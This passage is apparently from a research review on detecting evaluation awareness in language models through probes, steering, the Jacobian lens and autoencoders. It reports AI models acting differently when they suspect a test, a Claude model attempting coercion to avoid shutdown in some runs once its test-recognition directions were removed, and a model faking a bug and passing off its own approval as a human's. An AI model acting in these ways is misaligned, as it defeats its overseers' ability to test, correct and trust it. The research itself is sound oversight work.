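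Both probes then classified all 920 prompts from two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. Researchers use these collections to test models, so the result also suggests that the paired probe hadn't learned to recognise evaluations in general.

Even a paired probe without these problems would have learned a fact about where the prompt came from. If a student and a benchmark supplied the same question, and nothing else in the context differed, the activations would be identical and no readout could distinguish the two sources. The model would interpret the question the same way both times, and it might be wrong in one of the two cases.

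### What the model says when asked

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models whether chat transcripts came from evaluations. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. On Devbunova's prompts, the highest AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 on the transcripts to 0.491 on these prompts, because it relied on format and labeled nearly all the user messages in benchmark layout as evaluations.

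This is the same model that Devbunova probed, which makes the 94.5% harder to interpret. These cases are false positives if the probe is supposed to identify where a prompt came from, but the model apparently makes the same mistake when asked. By the misreading test, a probe that reads the model's interpretation should share that mistake, as the standard probe did. The paired probe mostly avoided it, so it may track the facts about the prompts more closely than the standard probe does, and the model's judgement of them less closely.

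A simple detector of lettered options would also make the model's mistake, so the standard probe hasn't passed the test either. To distinguish a probe for the model's judgement from a layout detector, a researcher could put a sentence such as "My daughter is stuck on this homework question" before a benchmark question, and ask the model in a separate run whether it is being tested. If the model now answers no, the probe's reading on the benchmark question should change, while a layout detector should still classify it as an evaluation. This check is imperfect, since asking the model may itself prompt the judgement.

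### Do the probes survive rewriting?

Nayan and colleagues conclude that format explains much of the models' behaviour, but that the models' activations also contain a signal independent of format. Their main evidence comes from Gemma 2 9B. They rewrote prompts in three ways, which lowered the model's own accuracy at recognising evaluations from 57.5% to between 33.8% and 51.0%. A logistic regression probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones.

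But these rewrites only added a fixed passage before or after the prompt, such as a request for JSON output or a statement that the assistant was being tested, so the probe could still use the original words and layout. The result shows that the added text disrupted the model more than the probe, but not that the probe was detecting an abstract notion of being in a test.

The probes did much worse on Devbunova's prompts, which are a stricter test. Across ten Gemma models, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.631 to 0.752, and the average over layers from 0.459 to 0.601. The probes were trained on separate material, so they couldn't have learned the differences between Devbunova's four groups in training. Still, picking the best of up to 47 layers after the fact inflates the best-layer scores.

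Nayan and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once. Adding the evaluation direction reduced the model's AUROC on the chat transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while adding a random vector gave 0.685. They report that random vectors reproduced none of the effects, but subtracting the random vector lowered the AUROC to 0.608, almost as much as subtracting the evaluation direction did (0.601).

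Their results on harmful requests raise a further doubt about what the direction represents. Steering towards "evaluation" raised Llama's compliance rate by 7.5 percentage points, while steering with the random vector lowered it by 2.5 points. But in another experiment, telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points across 35 models. If the direction represented a belief about being in a test, we would expect both interventions to change compliance the same way, although Llama could differ from the average.

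### Does the cue change with size?

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, propose that small models recognise tests by their format and larger ones by reasoning about the situation. They asked six models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. Llama 3.3 70B then sorted the explanations by the main clue they cited:

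| Model | Layout or artificial-looking details | Reasoning about the purpose, or recognising a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 37.0% |

The larger models cite other clues more often, but they all still mostly cite surface features of the prompt. Larger models may also just write better explanations. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that an explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

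They also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in the two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Mini and 45% in Medium. This shows that the classification used more of the text in Medium, but it could still have relied on layout, which can also be spread over many tokens.

The layer results don't support the paper's title. Singh and Chaudhary trained probes in the same way as Nguyen and colleagues and tested them on prompts labelled as testing or deployment, without controlling for format. The highest AUROC rises with size in the Gemma models, from 0.61 to 0.75 and 0.79, but better detection of layout would produce the same rise. In Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC drops from 0.79 at layer 16 to 0.46 at the next layer. Several layers listed for Phi-3 Medium score 0.22, so the probe usually ranks the prompts the wrong way round.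 The paper plots each score's distance from 0.5, which makes these failures look like strong signals. The columns for the two largest models may be swapped, because the paper lists 40 layers for Gemma 3 12B, while Nayan and colleagues list 47.

Nayan and colleagues' format-controlled probes are a more direct check because they covered the same three sizes of Gemma 3. The best AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions were 0.745 at 1 billion parameters, 0.673 at 4 billion and 0.728 at 12 billion, which show no sign that larger models represent context more clearly once format is controlled. The 1-billion-parameter version also did best of the models when asked to classify those prompts.

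### Probe scores and spoken suspicion

If a probe detects a model's suspicion that it is being tested, its score should be related to how often the model voices that suspicion. Heidari and colleagues tested this on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probes from prompts saying that the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. All six probes separated chat messages from honesty tests with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models then answered 1,000 of the honesty tests three times each, and another model rated the replies for signs that the model thought it was being tested.

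The probe's score barely predicted these ratings. The highest correlation at any layer was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than the highest correlation for random directions. However, the test was very unlikely to find a strong relation, because all 1,000 prompts were evaluations, with no ordinary prompts for comparison, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies received the lowest rating. A model may also suspect a test without saying so, which is what the probes are meant to detect.

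Steering along the same direction did raise the ratings, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction can make a model talk about evaluation, but we can't infer from this what it represents in an unsteered model. In the Olmo models, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, probes could already separate the two kinds of prompt in the base versions. A model could distinguish types of document in order to predict them without suspecting anything about its own situation.

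### Readouts that don't start from labelled prompts

All these probes learn from prompts or answers that researchers have labelled. The Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say, needs no labels. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an artificial scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown by coercing someone. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" at positions early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

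The researchers then removed the directions for these and related words, such as "simulation" and "scenario", at every token in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted the coercion in none of the 180 runs before the removal and in 13 (7%) afterwards. In most of the other runs it still refused and gave ethical reasons.

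The drop in stated suspicion is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lens selects directions that make a model say particular words. Removing them could stop the model from writing "this is a test" even if it still represented the situation as one. The change in behaviour is better evidence that the model used a representation of being tested. However, the researchers don't report removing an equal number of unrelated word directions in this experiment, so removing so many directions could have made the model's judgement worse in general. Removing the directions for words like "fake" and "sham" might also make a model worse at recognising dishonest conduct, including its own.

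Natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions can contain false statements, have also found signs of unstated suspicion. Researchers applied one to about 94,000 points just before Claude Opus 4.6 replied in automated safety audits. At 198 of them (0.2%), the description identified the situation as a test but the model's output didn't. These descriptions alone don't show that the suspicion affected the replies. Since the audits really were tests, the autoencoder might also have inferred this from clues in the text, whether or not the model suspected it.

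Gurnee and colleagues compared these flags with a score based on how highly the lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation" relative to 100 unrelated words. The score had an AUROC of 0.853 on the flagged points and 594 others. This is some evidence that the signal is not an artifact of either method, but both methods use the same activations and could be picking up the same clues. The score also fell on all eleven sets of tests when researchers rewrote the prompts to look more like real use, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. The model may have become less suspicious, or the lens may have been responding to how the prompts looked.

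### What a false positive looks like

A probe's typical false positive is an ordinary request formatted like an exam. Relying on the probe's scores could therefore make testing worse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest having a language model revise test prompts until a probe scores them as more authentic. If the probe detects layout, this process could remove the lettered options and make the prompts score as more authentic, while the model remains just as likely to interpret them as tests.

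The words in the lens's readout are ambiguous. "Fictional" may appear because a user wants to discuss a novel, or because the model is playing a character. "Fake" may describe the model's own conduct. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. "Fake" filled the readout while the model wavered between inventing the bug and making another honest attempt. In another case, "fake" and "fraud" appeared as the model passed off its own approval as a human's. An auditor who counted these words as signs of evaluation awareness would mistake evidence of misconduct for evidence that the model suspected a test. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a language model to filter out cases such as discussions of actual fiction.

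Comparisons with real use also suggest how often the lens score misleads. The score was higher on 12 of 16 sets of evaluations than in coding sessions with real users, but higher than in ordinary chats on only 10. Because the autoencoder flagged so few of the 94,000 points, even a fairly good score would mostly pick out points that the autoencoder had not flagged. With an AUROC of about 0.85, a threshold that caught 75% of the flagged points would typically also catch about 20% of the others. The lens would then pick out about 150 points that the autoencoder had flagged and nearly 19,000 that it had not. Some of those 19,000 could be suspicions that the autoencoder missed, so an auditor would still need evidence from the model's behaviour to decide which were genuine.
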